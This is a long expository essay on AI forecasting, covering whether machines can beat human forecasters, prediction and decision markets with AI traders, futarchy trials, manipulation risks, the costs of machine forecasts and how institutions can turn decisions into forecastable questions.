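The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will become much more accurate than people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI far outperforms people only at tasks where human limitations matter, such as chess, where people calculate slowly. In other tasks, they say, much of the error is irreducible because events are partly random, and people are already close to the best achievable accuracy. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools.

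The Brier score makes the claim more exact. A forecaster who states the true chance $p$ still expects a score of $p(1-p)$, but that chance depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a machine finds everything a trained human finds and then something more, which changes the chance from $p$ to $p'$. On average, the best possible score becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[p'(1-p')]=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]-\mathbb{E}[(p'-p)^2].$$

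If the public news makes an event 50% likely, the floor on forecast error is 0.25. If deeper research would show that half of such events are 70% likely and the other half 30%, the floor drops to 0.21. So the existence of chance isn't enough to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which also requires that trained people already find nearly everything that would change the odds.

De Neufville gives a reason to doubt that. He says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He also says Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, from the Ethiopian election board's files, to answer one tournament question. This speed lets a system find information that a human would have skipped.

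The results since 2025 fit both views. Machines that reach the human level and stop there would confirm the prediction, but for a while they would look the same as machines on their way past it. On Metaculus, Wilson found no significant change in the bots' standing between spring and summer 2026 (p = 0.784). The Pros led by 0.26 points in summer, but the p-value for that lead implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either side could have a real advantage. Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench clearly beat the market prices they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. A ceiling would produce that result, but so would a sample too small to reveal a modest edge. Some earlier papers reported that language models beat superforecasters, but they used questions that had already resolved, and *AI forecasting in 2026* questions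 those results because later information can leak into such tests.

None of these comparisons includes the opponent that Narayanan and Kapoor named. ForecastBench covers much besides geopolitics, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that it doesn't capture teamwork. The prediction is also imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for people's poor calibration, and if the "simple automated tools" include a machine forecaster, the human team can hardly lose. A fair test would give the same geopolitical questions to superforecasters working in teams and to the best machines. The humans would have ordinary software but no AI forecasts, and the test would be repeated as the models improve. Alexander, who has found no decisive refutation of the claim, wrote in July 2026 that the answer should start to become clear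 within a year and be decisive within two.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the supporters' case could still hold, because it depends on getting forecasts of top human quality on far more questions, which doesn't require machines to be better than people. Chance is a bigger problem for forecasts about the distant future. Gardner says superforecasters have proven accurate up to a year or two ahead, and he expects more computing power to extend that range only somewhat. Phillips's question about state AI laws, with its June 2028 deadline, was already near the limit of that range when he proposed it.

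## The case for markets, with AI systems as the traders

Schwarz sees little point in having AI systems bet against one another, because they will research a question even when no prize is offered. But an institution that asks several systems still has to decide which to believe. In his July essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines two people whose AI forecasters disagree about whether a candidate would make a good president. A company may have biased one of them, a government may have required a bias, or both may have absorbed errors from their training text. If the systems bet against each other, he argues, people should use the one that wins money from the others. Someone who trusts none of them can use the market price, which combines all their forecasts. He thinks people will soon get accurate forecasts more easily from an AI than from a market, and will need markets mainly for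 a single number that both sides of a dispute can accept.

Existing markets sometimes give different forecasts for the same question. Dune, a company that analyses blockchain data, compared how Kalshi and Polymarket priced the number of interest-rate cuts the US Federal Reserve would make in 2025. Both ended at three, which was right, but only after 347 trading days of disagreement and revision. An institution that wanted a single forecast would have to choose in advance which market to use.

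### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, Hanson goes further and proposes letting prices make the decision. He argues that countries often adopt harmful policies even though people who understood them had good reasons to object, and that putting those experts in charge wouldn't help, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might start from GDP and add health, leisure or inequality. Speculators bet on what the measure will be if a proposed policy passes and if it doesn't. When the prices clearly imply that the policy would raise welfare, it becomes law. The market then cancels and refunds all bets that were conditional on the option not chosen.

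Hanson's evidence is the record of ordinary betting and futures markets. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, and an Iowa election market that was closer to the result than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons. However, these markets were used only to predict, and nobody had promised to act on their prices. Such a promise changes what traders stand to gain.

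Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a looser version in 2024 and called it "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his method for comparing two options, in which people trade three contracts. The first is a bet on which option will win. The second pays the value of some measure if option A wins and nothing otherwise, and the third does the same for option B. Suppose the first contract implies a 40% chance of A, and the second trades at \$20. The market's estimate of the measure under A is then 20 ÷ 0.4, or \$50. If the third trades at \$27, the estimate under B is 27 ÷ 0.6, or \$45, so A looks better.

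Buterin thought that the most interesting uses would be millions of small markets on decisions of little consequence. Such markets usually fail because skilled traders won't do a detailed analysis to earn a few hundred dollars, and because there are too few naive traders for them to profit from, according to Coinlive's *From prediction markets to info finance*, a translation of his essay. He expected AI to make even a market with \$10 of trading informative, according to DailyCoin's *Vitalik Buterin Challenges Prediction Markets to Join “Info Finance”*. He wanted the market to be the "engine" and some trusted mechanism outside it to be the "steering wheel", which is the role of the vote on values in futarchy.

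### What a sponsor pays

If naive traders won't pay for the information, whoever wants it has to. Hanson's 2007 paper describes an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, which lets a sponsor do this at a capped cost. A trader who disagrees with the current price $q$ moves it to a new price $r$. When the question settles, the trader receives

$$b\ln\frac{r}{q}\ \text{ if the event happened,}\qquad b\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}\ \text{ if it did not,}$$

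where $b$ is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses, and a negative amount means that the trader pays. Each trader's score starts from the previous trader's price, so the steps in between cancel out and the sponsor's total bill depends only on the first and last prices. If the market opens at 50% and ends certain of the right answer, the bill is $b\ln 2$. With $b$ at \$100 that is about \$69, however many people trade, and 10,000 such questions cost at most about \$693,000.

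That cap applies to markets that open at 50%. A market that opens at 10% can cost the sponsor \$230 if the event happens, but the expected cost is at most \$33 if 10% was a fair estimate. Hanson points out that a sponsor minimises the expected cost by opening at its own best estimate. A cheap AI forecast could supply that estimate, and the subsidy would then pay only for improvements on it.

The subsidy is small from the trader's side too. Someone who rightly believes that an event priced at 50% has a 70% chance stands to win \$34 or lose \$51, for an expected profit of about \$8, which is too little to justify a day of an analyst's time. Alexander's forecast from FutureSearch cost \$8, so an AI trader paying that price would roughly break even. The next trader, who can refine 70% to 72%, expects to earn about 10 cents. A \$69 subsidy therefore pays for roughly one careful forecast. For hundreds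 of AI agents to bet on every question, as Alexander imagines, their research would have to cost pennies, or the sponsor would have to choose a much larger $b$.

Hanson shows that once a sponsor has funded markets on rain on Monday and rain on Tuesday, the logarithmic scoring rule needs no further subsidy to price combinations of the two, such as rain on Tuesday given rain on Monday. Such a conditional bet also leaves the price of rain on Monday unchanged, which no other scoring rule guarantees. This would suit policy questions, because a bet on what a law would do wouldn't change the estimated chance that it passes. But the computing needed to keep all the prices consistent can become unmanageable.

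### What cheap labour leaves unsolved

AI traders make research cheaper, but they still need money to bet with. The trader in the example has to set aside \$51 until the question settles, so 10,000 similar trades would lock up about \$511,000. Polymarket also requires money to back its contracts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) describes how one Yes contract and one No contract can together always be exchanged for a dollar after the question settles, so that dollar has to be available. Some of the money may come from members of the public. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that users of the investing app Public can now have AI agents trade event contracts for them. Those users will pick the markets that interest them, which may not be the ones a ministry needs.

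Someone also has to decide how each market resolves. Polymarket refers disputes, such as whether the company Strategy sold bitcoin in May, to a vote by holders of a particular digital token, and Fortune (2026) notes that a few large holders often determine the result. Alexander hopes that AI will help people write resolution criteria that nobody can exploit. No event would ever settle some questions. Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, gives the example of whether AI models seek reward, and suggests contracts that never expire, whose fair price is the expected direction of future evidence.

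Conditional markets return everyone's money if the condition isn't met, which lowers the profit traders can expect. If a policy has a one-in-ten chance of passing, a trader who would expect to make \$8 on an ordinary question expects only 80 cents on a question about that policy's effects. Alexander gives refunds as one reason platforms have been slow to offer such markets, and competition from sports betting as another. An institution that asks an AI forecaster directly avoids the refund problem because there are no trades to refund.

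### When the price makes the decision

Refunds do more damage when the decision maker always takes the option with the best price. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. One trader knows that A's chance is really 70% and agrees about B. If the trader only corrects A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B, the market on A refunds its bets, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The market on B refunds the false bets, and with $b$ at \$100 the trader expects to make \$2.16 on A.

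In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fix this if the decision maker always takes the top option. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that traders have a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, nobody will see how it would have turned out, so no payment can depend on whether a trader told the truth about it.

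Their remedy is to choose at random, with most of the probability on the best option, and to divide each payoff by the probability of the option chosen. Suppose the manager hires B with 99% probability and A with 1%. If A gets the job, payoffs in A's market are 100 times larger. The trader who moved A's price from 60% to 70% now wins \$1,542 if A finishes on time and loses \$2,877 if not, for an average gain of \$216. Because A has only a 1% chance of being hired, the trade's expected profit is again \$2.16, whether or not B's price is higher. Pushing B's price down to 69% would gain the trader nothing and cost an expected \$3.07. The remedy also restores the reward for researching options that are unlikely to be chosen.

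Hiring A one time in a hundred lowers the manager's average chance of an on-time finish by only a tenth of a percentage point, but it makes the possible losses in the market much larger. The sponsor of a market on A that opened at 50% could now lose \$6,931, up from \$69. As the probability of choosing A shrinks towards zero, the possible loss grows without limit. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, suggests that an insurer could take over the sponsor's risk. But traders would still have to risk \$2,877 for an expected \$2.16, and the theorem assumes that they don't mind risk. It also covers only one trade at a time, so a trader may still bluff early to profit from other people's mistakes later.

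The remedy therefore suits Buterin's small questions far better than Hanson's laws. A sponsor with 10,000 minor choices between two options would take the worse one about 100 times, and the large payoffs would roughly average out. A government can't accept a 1% chance of adopting a policy it expects to be disastrous. Chen and colleagues concede that even the manager in their example could not make traders believe the slower developer might be hired, and without that belief the incentive disappears. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that traders don't need to know the decision rule as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen.

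A decision maker can avoid the lottery in at least two ways. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from a single expert by paying them, for instance, a share of whatever the chosen option earns. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) finds that, under certain conditions, a decision maker can safely take the top option if everyone reports at once, without seeing the other reports. Both methods would be easy to arrange with AI systems, but neither produces the open, constantly corrected price that makes a market attractive.

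### Trials with real decisions

MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, has run futarchy since November 2023. It serves DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), online groups whose members hold tokens and control a shared treasury through software. For each proposal, people trade the group's token in two markets, one that applies if the proposal passes and one that applies if it fails. According to Bankless, the software carries out the proposal if the average price in the first market is at least 3% higher than in the second. Proposals are judged by the token's price, so nobody has to define welfare or wait years to measure it. The rule has no random element, so traders still have an incentive to misreport.

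The sums traded were small at first. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine organisations by early 2025. After a redesign in May 2024, traders made 10,318 trades worth \$2.26 million, about \$219 each and roughly \$54,000 per decision. Trading on proposals rose from \$205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to \$3.6 million in the fourth, when the market also approved a token sale that raised \$10 million, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. But MetaDAO's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was \$556,000, down almost 80%, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*.

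Some of these markets overruled the people in charge. Bankless mentions one that destroyed some of MetaDAO's own tokens against its team's wishes, and another that closed an investment group and returned its members' money. A binding market might therefore take effect even if a director would rather not see a bad forecast, as long as the director can't switch it off. But at MetaDAO, any three of six key holders can together remove or cancel proposals, according to a filing that Blockworks summarises.

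None of this shows whether the markets chose well, because MetaDAO had nothing to compare them with. A 2025 trial by Optimism, which runs a group of linked networks on Ethereum, compared play-money markets with its existing Grants Council. Each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive a grant, with the aim of increasing the deposits that users held in those projects on Optimism's networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected fake accounts. Two of the five picks were the same. After 84 days, deposits in the markets' picks had grown by about \$32.5 million more than in the council's.

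Most of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth and missed by a single point. The markets picked the two biggest winners but also the worst performer among the projects either side chose. By one participant's tally, traders forecast a gain of about \$239 million for their five picks, and the real gain was about \$31 million. The project they ranked first gained nothing, so the error was not just a uniform overestimate, which would have left the ranking and therefore the choice unchanged. Because the markets used play money, traders risked no real money by exaggerating, and projects that wanted a grant had a reason to exaggerate.

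A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, found that projects' earlier growth seemed to explain their later growth better than the grants did, so the markets may have picked projects that would have grown anyway. The council objected in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* that it had ranked projects without knowing how they would use the money. Optimism's managers replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. The markets and the council each made only three picks that the other didn't, so the trial provides little evidence about which method is better.

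Neither trial was designed to test AI traders. The closest evidence is a simulation in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022), which used a decision market to combine the information of learning programs that had to choose repeatedly among options. The programs were able to learn the task from the market's payoffs. This is encouraging about the mechanism, but simulated agents can't refuse to trade at bad odds or profit from the decision itself.

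### Manipulation

Outsiders who care about a decision may be willing to lose money to change the price. K&L Gates (2026), a law firm, describes reported attempts to use trades to influence how people see elections and wars. Hanson argues that anyone who spots a biased price can profit by correcting it, so the manipulator's losses attract better-informed traders.

Under the market maker's formula with $b$ at \$100, someone who pushes a fair price of 50% up to 90% expects to lose \$51, and the traders who push it back expect to gain the same amount. AI traders strengthen Hanson's case because they can watch thousands of small markets that no person would check. MetaDAO's use of an average price also helps, since a manipulator has to hold the false price for days while others bet against it. But a firm that hopes to win a \$1 million contract could easily accept a \$51 loss, and even a hundred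 rounds would cost it only about \$5,100. A sponsor would have to raise the subsidy as the amount outsiders could gain increases, so the budget of \$693,000 for 10,000 questions makes sense only for decisions that nobody has much reason to rig.

Hanson's answer is weaker still when the market cancels bets on rejected options. A firm that wants to block a rival's bid can bet against it, and if the price falls enough that the rival loses, the firm gets its money back. The firm can lose money only if other traders restore the price and the rival wins. Choosing at random with scaled payoffs would close this loophole, because the firm would then expect to lose money on its false bets even if it lowered the price.

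Correcting the price also doesn't stop people from tampering with the facts behind it. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people have a stake in it. Alexander mentions gamblers who threatened journalists to cover up news that would have lost the gamblers a bet. Hundreds of AI traders would not catch that if they all relied on the journalist's report. If an institution asks an AI forecaster directly, nobody has a bet to protect, though people who stand to gain from the decision would still have reason to mislead the forecaster.

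## What machine forecasts cost, and how many questions they can cover

An institution that asks forecasters directly, rather than through a market, pays for people's time or for computing. The best-documented human effort is the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, five teams recruited thousands of people, who answered about 100 questions a year. Forecasting took roughly an hour a week, and the winning team paid its members a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. That is about \$4 an hour, though many members put in dozens of hours a week and so earned far less per hour. Four of the five teams struggled to find and keep enough people.

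Even labour this cheap adds up when so many people answer the same question. If 2,000 people each received \$200 a year, the gift cards alone would cost \$400,000 a year, or \$4,000 a question at 100 questions a year. At that rate, the four years of data that IARPA (2017) released cover only about 400 questions, though they contain millions of forecasts.

Smaller paid teams cost less. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* offered proven forecasters \$200 a month in 2025 for eight to ten hours of work, including written reasons and regular updates. At that rate of \$20–25 an hour, ten forecasters spending three hours each on a question would cost \$600–750.

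A commissioned panel costs even more, but it is unclear how much more. In July, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a superforecaster team costs tens of thousands of dollars, but in November he put it at thousands. Neither figure is a supplier's quote. Metaculus asks clients to get in touch, helps them decide which questions to ask, and then selects a team of its Pros. For the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Pros updated their forecasts throughout a respiratory-disease season and supplied monthly reports. Much of what a client buys is this supporting work, and the price of a machine forecast doesn't include most of it.

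### The eight-dollar forecast

In July, at FutureSearch's invitation, Alexander asked the company's system about the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040. Two minutes in, the system had started three subagents (further AI agents that each research part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with reasons and 212 cited sources. It charged \$8 for the research and the forecast. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

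The machine did roughly what a skilled person would have done, for much less money. The agreement is weak evidence that 7% is right, because all three may have relied on the same published material. The question won't resolve for fourteen years, and a single outcome can't show whether 7% or 20% was the better estimate.

FutureSearch's product guide, *Forecast*, now lists prices lower than what Alexander paid. A question costs \$2–5 and takes five to ten minutes at the default setting, or \$0.25–3 and three to five minutes at the cheaper one. Conditional forecasts are available only at the higher rate. Ten thousand forecasts at the default setting would cost \$20,000–50,000, about the same as one human panel based on Alexander's July estimate.

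Other developers quote prices a hundred or a thousand times lower, but for less work. Research is expensive because an agent reads so much. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an agent that searches ten times and gets ten results each time needs 100 extra model calls to summarise them. The lowest prices leave out some of this expense. Lightning Rod's *Foresight V4* advertises a small model whose low-cost mode works from background material already gathered. *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark in which 27 model set-ups each went through 300 questions three times, leaves search charges out of its total of \$949.50. *Foresight Arena* (2026) includes a web search in its estimate, but its agent can also look up the current market price.

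| System | Cost per forecast |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch, default setting | \$2–5 |
| FutureSearch, cheaper setting | \$0.25–3 |
| *Foresight Arena*, with Claude Opus 4 | 1–4 cents |
| *OracleProto*, average | about 4 cents |
| Lightning Rod, low-cost mode | 0.33 cents |

A single cheap run can also be unreliable. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that one run may miss a key article or settle on the wrong base rate, and that a plain average of many runs is hard to improve on. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* reports that eight runs of the same agent landed on both sides of 50% for 38% of 200 questions chosen for their difficulty. Averaging eight runs would help there, at eight times the cost. On another 45% of the questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side, which averaging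 can't fix, though some of those events may simply have been surprising.

### A hundred thousand forecasts about 500 companies

In November 2026 the forecasting company Mantic cut the cost of forecasts in which the AI does its own research. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, explains how the company trained an agent from a small model called Inkling 2 Small. On 200 numerical questions not seen in training, the agent was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort, at one fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic ran this test itself, and some of the questions came from its own platform.

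The saving also excludes the work of building the agent. About 848,000 numerical questions resolved on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi in 2026, but only about 3,900 remained after Mantic removed duplicates, sport, weather, crypto prices and trivia, so it had language models write 45,000 more from the news. It also built its own dated archive of news, economic data and every past version of Wikipedia, because requesting the material from outside services would have stretched the training run to about nine years. Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, recommends reporting development cost separately from cost per query. A development bill of \$500,000, for example, would add \$5 to each of the first 100,000 forecasts.

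An institution with fifty questions has little reason to care about any of this, since even at \$5 each they cost \$250. Mantic's demonstration was of a kind where the price does matter. For every company in the S&P 500, the agent forecast 2027 revenue and earnings per share, first as a baseline and then under 50 geopolitical and economic scenarios. It took each scenario both ways, as if it happened and as if it didn't:

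$$500 \times 2 \times (1 + 50 \times 2) = 101{,}000.$$

That is an impressive output, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. Each scenario will either happen or not, so half of the 100,000 scenario forecasts will depend on a condition that turns out to be false, and nobody can score those. The other half, along with the baselines, will be scored against only 1,000 numbers, because each company will report one revenue figure and one earnings figure for the year. If the agent has misjudged a company's revenue, about 51 forecasts will probably be wrong together. A recession it didn't expect would make tens of thousands wrong.

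These are also companies that analysts already follow closely. In an earlier test on past data, Mantic forecast quarterly revenue two days before companies announced it. Its forecast for Comcast in the second quarter of 2025 was \$29.81 billion, the same as one published analyst consensus, and the actual figure was \$30.31 billion. An investor who had seen the consensus would have learned nothing more from Mantic's forecast. But the data company LSEG reports that about half of the world's listed companies have no analyst forecasts, and an equally good forecast for one of those would give investors new information.

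### What a machine adds to a market price

If an active prediction market already covers a question, a ministry can read the market price for free, so a machine forecast is worth paying for only if it is more accurate than that price or adds information the price lacks.

Alur and colleagues tested both on 1,610 questions from liquid markets, meaning those with plenty of trading. Their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. A worse forecaster can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two events both happen. The market had given them 90% and 50%, for a Brier score of 0.13, and the machine had given them 40% and 80%, for a score of 0.20. The average of the two forecasts is 65% for each event, which scores 0.1225 and beats both. More generally, write $m$ for the market's error on a question (its probability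 minus the outcome) and $a$ for the machine's. Giving the machine at least a little weight improves on the price whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[ma] < \mathbb{E}[m^2].$$

A machine that copies the price has $a=m$ and adds nothing, however good its score looks.

Copying the market price matters on ForecastBench because forecasters see a price about ten days old when they answer. Dominus calculated in August 2026 that someone who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's accuracy index. None of the 527 forecasters clearly beat the market, and 442 did significantly worse. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to clearly beating it. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so it is fair to test them without correcting for the number of tests. On that basis, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017).

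This test is stricter than a buyer needs, because a forecaster passes only if its forecasts alone beat the market price. Some of the 442 might still improve on the price when combined with it, as Bridgewater's system did. Dominus also found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Half of the benchmark's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement.

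Trading results are mixed. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned \$35 into \$2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said it couldn't do so again because it had already made the easy profits and competitors had entered the market. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it. FutureSearch (2026) publishes both gains and losses. Its simulated prediction-market portfolio fell from \$100,000 to \$80,363 between April and August 2026, with 24 bets won and 21 lost. Its simulated stock portfolio gained 27.5% in a year, against 23.5% for the S&P 500. Forty-five bets and one year of stock prices are not enough data to separate skill from luck.

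Machine forecasts probably add a little information beyond the price in a busy market, so most of what an institution could gain from them must come from questions that no market covers. There are many such questions, since Mantic estimates that the major prediction markets together cover only about 1,000 interesting global issues.

### Accuracy without a price to lean on

Much less is known about how accurate machines are on such questions. ForecastBench tested its own simple models on the same market questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with the price, still less than they would have scored by copying it, and 51.5 without it, barely better than guesswork. Those models couldn't search for news, so a full forecasting system should do much better.

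Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, come closer to the situation of an institution without a market. They gave 12 models a searchable archive of 18.8 million news articles, hid the market price, and had them forecast 230 past Polymarket events at several dates, using only articles published by then. Searching improved every model's Brier score, and the forecasts got better as events unfolded. Every model was still less accurate than the market. The best scored 0.546 and the market 0.498, a gap of about 10%. (Most of these events had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.)

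Researchers have tested machine forecasts least on the questions where they could add most. A forecast only 10% worse than a busy market's would be valuable where no market exists, but Ye and colleagues kept only events with regular trading and enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. A question about whether a department's new payroll system will be ready by April has neither. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price either, but they come from public data series with a long history, and the payroll system has no such history.

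An institution could run its own test by comparing the machine's forecasts with those of its staff. If the difference in their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, then with 400 independent settled questions the average difference has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{400} = 0.01$, which is just enough to detect a gap of 0.02. The machine forecasts would cost at most \$2,000 at FutureSearch's default rate. Collecting 400 staff forecasts, and finding 400 questions that settle soon enough to be useful, would be much harder.

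### The work that remains

Writing the questions can cost more than forecasting the answers. Metaculus once offered essay writers \$25 for each forecasting question they supplied. At that rate 10,000 questions would cost \$250,000, at least five times as much as the forecasts. AI can write questions far more cheaply, as it did for Mantic using the news, but an institution's questions depend on plans and constraints that only its staff know. FutureSearch gives the example of a business that wants to know how many subscribers it will have if it holds its price. Without any facts about the business, the system forecast between 660 and 22,000 subscribers, a range too wide to plan around. Given two sentences about current subscribers, cancellations and new sign-ups, it forecast between 1,900 and 2,480, though a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

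Checking the reasons behind a forecast can cost more than the forecast itself. Reading Alexander's 212 sources at a minute each would take three and a half hours and cost about \$88 at the upper end of RAND's hourly rate, while the forecast cost \$8. In practice, a reader will look at the few sources that matter most or ask another AI system to look for errors.

Settling 10,000 questions at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours of staff time. Software can do much of this when the answers are public, but someone inside the institution has to report internal outcomes, such as whether a payroll system was ready. Testing a system on past questions avoids the wait for outcomes but requires keeping later news out of the search results. *OracleProto*'s records for one period show 333,009 requests to filter out such news, compared with 84,188 to make forecasts.

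Forecasts also go out of date. Repeating 1,000 of them every week at \$2–5 each would cost \$104,000–260,000 a year. Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the cost of repeating forecasts by letting each model keep a notebook of its findings between forecast dates. The typical model's research costs fell by 24%, but accuracy improved for only six of the twelve models. It may be cheaper to repeat a forecast only when relevant news arrives.

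The staff time needed to read forecasts is harder to reduce. One person would need more than eight working weeks to read 10,000 forecasts once, at two minutes each. Staff will not read most of them, so software needs to pick out the few that have changed sharply or that contradict a current plan.

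## Turning an institution's decisions into questions that can be forecast

Staff would have far less to read if they asked only for forecasts that could change a decision. Finding the right questions takes work, because officials rarely express their worries in a form that can be scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* calls breaking a strategic issue into smaller parts "decomposition", and most methods for writing useful questions involve some version of it.

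### From a worry to a question

Suppose a health ministry depends on one overseas factory for an important medicine. A stockpile would cost \$10 million. A severe shortage next year would cost \$100 million, and the stockpile would prevent the entire loss. The ministry's experts think there is an 8% chance of such a shortage.

Staff would start by listing the options, which might include buying the stockpile, paying a second factory to keep spare capacity, or doing nothing. They would then name the outcome that matters, patients going without treatment, and look for uncertainties that could change the choice. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a method from RAND and Metaculus, favours factors that are both important to the policy and uncertain. Whether the factory will fail its next safety inspection probably qualifies. The exchange rate may be just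 as hard to predict, but it would hardly affect the decision.

Nobody keeps an agreed count of patients who go without a medicine, so staff need a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany that outcome. They might ask whether the medicines regulator will list the drug as in short supply for 60 days in a row before the end of next year. In the resolution criteria, they then have to specify which doses count and how the question resolves if the regulator lists the drug but a good substitute is available.

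Finally, staff work out the probability at which the ministry should act. The stockpile is worth buying if the chance of the \$100 million loss is above 10%. But that threshold applies to the loss, and the forecast is about the proxy. Suppose half of all official listings would lead to the costly kind of shortage, and there is a 1% chance of a costly shortage without a listing. If the chance of a listing is $x$, the chance of the loss is

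$$0.5x+0.01(1-x),$$

which reaches 10% when $x$ is about 18%. A forecast of 15% for the listing therefore means a chance of about 8.4% for the loss, and the ministry should keep its money. An official who compared the 15% directly with the 10% threshold would buy the stockpile by mistake.

### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to change a decision after seeing a forecast. *The Value of Information in War* attributes the theory to 1966 work by Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor.

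At an 8% chance, the ministry's expected loss is \$8 million, which is less than the price of the stockpile, so it doesn't buy. Suppose it can get a forecast of the chance of loss, which will be 20% three times in ten and about 2.9% otherwise. The average is still 8%, as it should be if the experts' estimate was sound. If the forecast is 20%, the expected loss is \$20 million, and buying the stockpile saves \$10 million on average. If it is 2.9%, the ministry still doesn't buy, so the forecast saves nothing. The expected value of getting the forecast is therefore 0.3 × \$10 million, or \$3 million.

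For a precaution that costs $C$ and fully prevents a loss $L$, with a current probability $p_0$ and a forecast $p$, the value is

$$\min(C,\,p_0L)-\mathbb{E}[\min(C,\,pL)].$$

In millions of dollars, that is 8 − (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.86) = 3. A forecast that never crosses 10% is worth nothing to the ministry, however accurate it is. Even a perfect forecast would be worth only \$7.2 million, because the ministry would save \$90 million in the 8% of cases where a shortage was coming.

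The \$3 million also depends on calibration. If a system gave 20% at random in three cases out of ten, when the real chance was always 8%, the ministry would spend \$10 million in those cases to avoid an expected loss of \$8 million. Following the forecasts would cost it an average of \$600,000 per decision.

Leaving out an option can distort this analysis. Suppose the contract with the second factory costs \$3 million and prevents half the loss. The contract is better than doing nothing if the chance of a shortage is above 6%, and the stockpile is better than the contract only above 14%. At 8%, the ministry should sign the contract, even without a new forecast. It should also pay attention to whether forecasts fall above or below 6% and 14%. The difference between 9% and 11%, which seemed decisive before, no longer matters because the contract is the best option at both.

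### Choosing questions by how far they would move a belief

It is hard to put a price on the outcomes of many important choices. A government considering the dangers of advanced AI, for example, can't easily say what a catastrophe would cost or which law would prevent it. FRI therefore values a question by how much its answer would change someone's belief about a bigger question. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees*, where the bigger question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

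A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at each of a few events that could come before a final outcome. It shows how likely each event is and how the probability of the outcome would change if the event happened. An event can be included as a warning sign even if it wouldn't cause the outcome. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that would greatly raise their estimate of the risk and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given date, often 2030. The person picked the best event, added detail, estimated the risk again assuming it had happened, and then repeated the exercise for later dates.

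A separate team, rather than the experts, wrote the resolution criteria. It drafted several versions of each question and looked for cases in which the criteria would give the wrong answer. This produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. The team then chose thirteen for a survey that allowed about twenty minutes per question.

To score a question, FRI measures how much uncertainty its answer would remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability $x$ is its entropy in bits,

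$$H(x)=-x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x),$$

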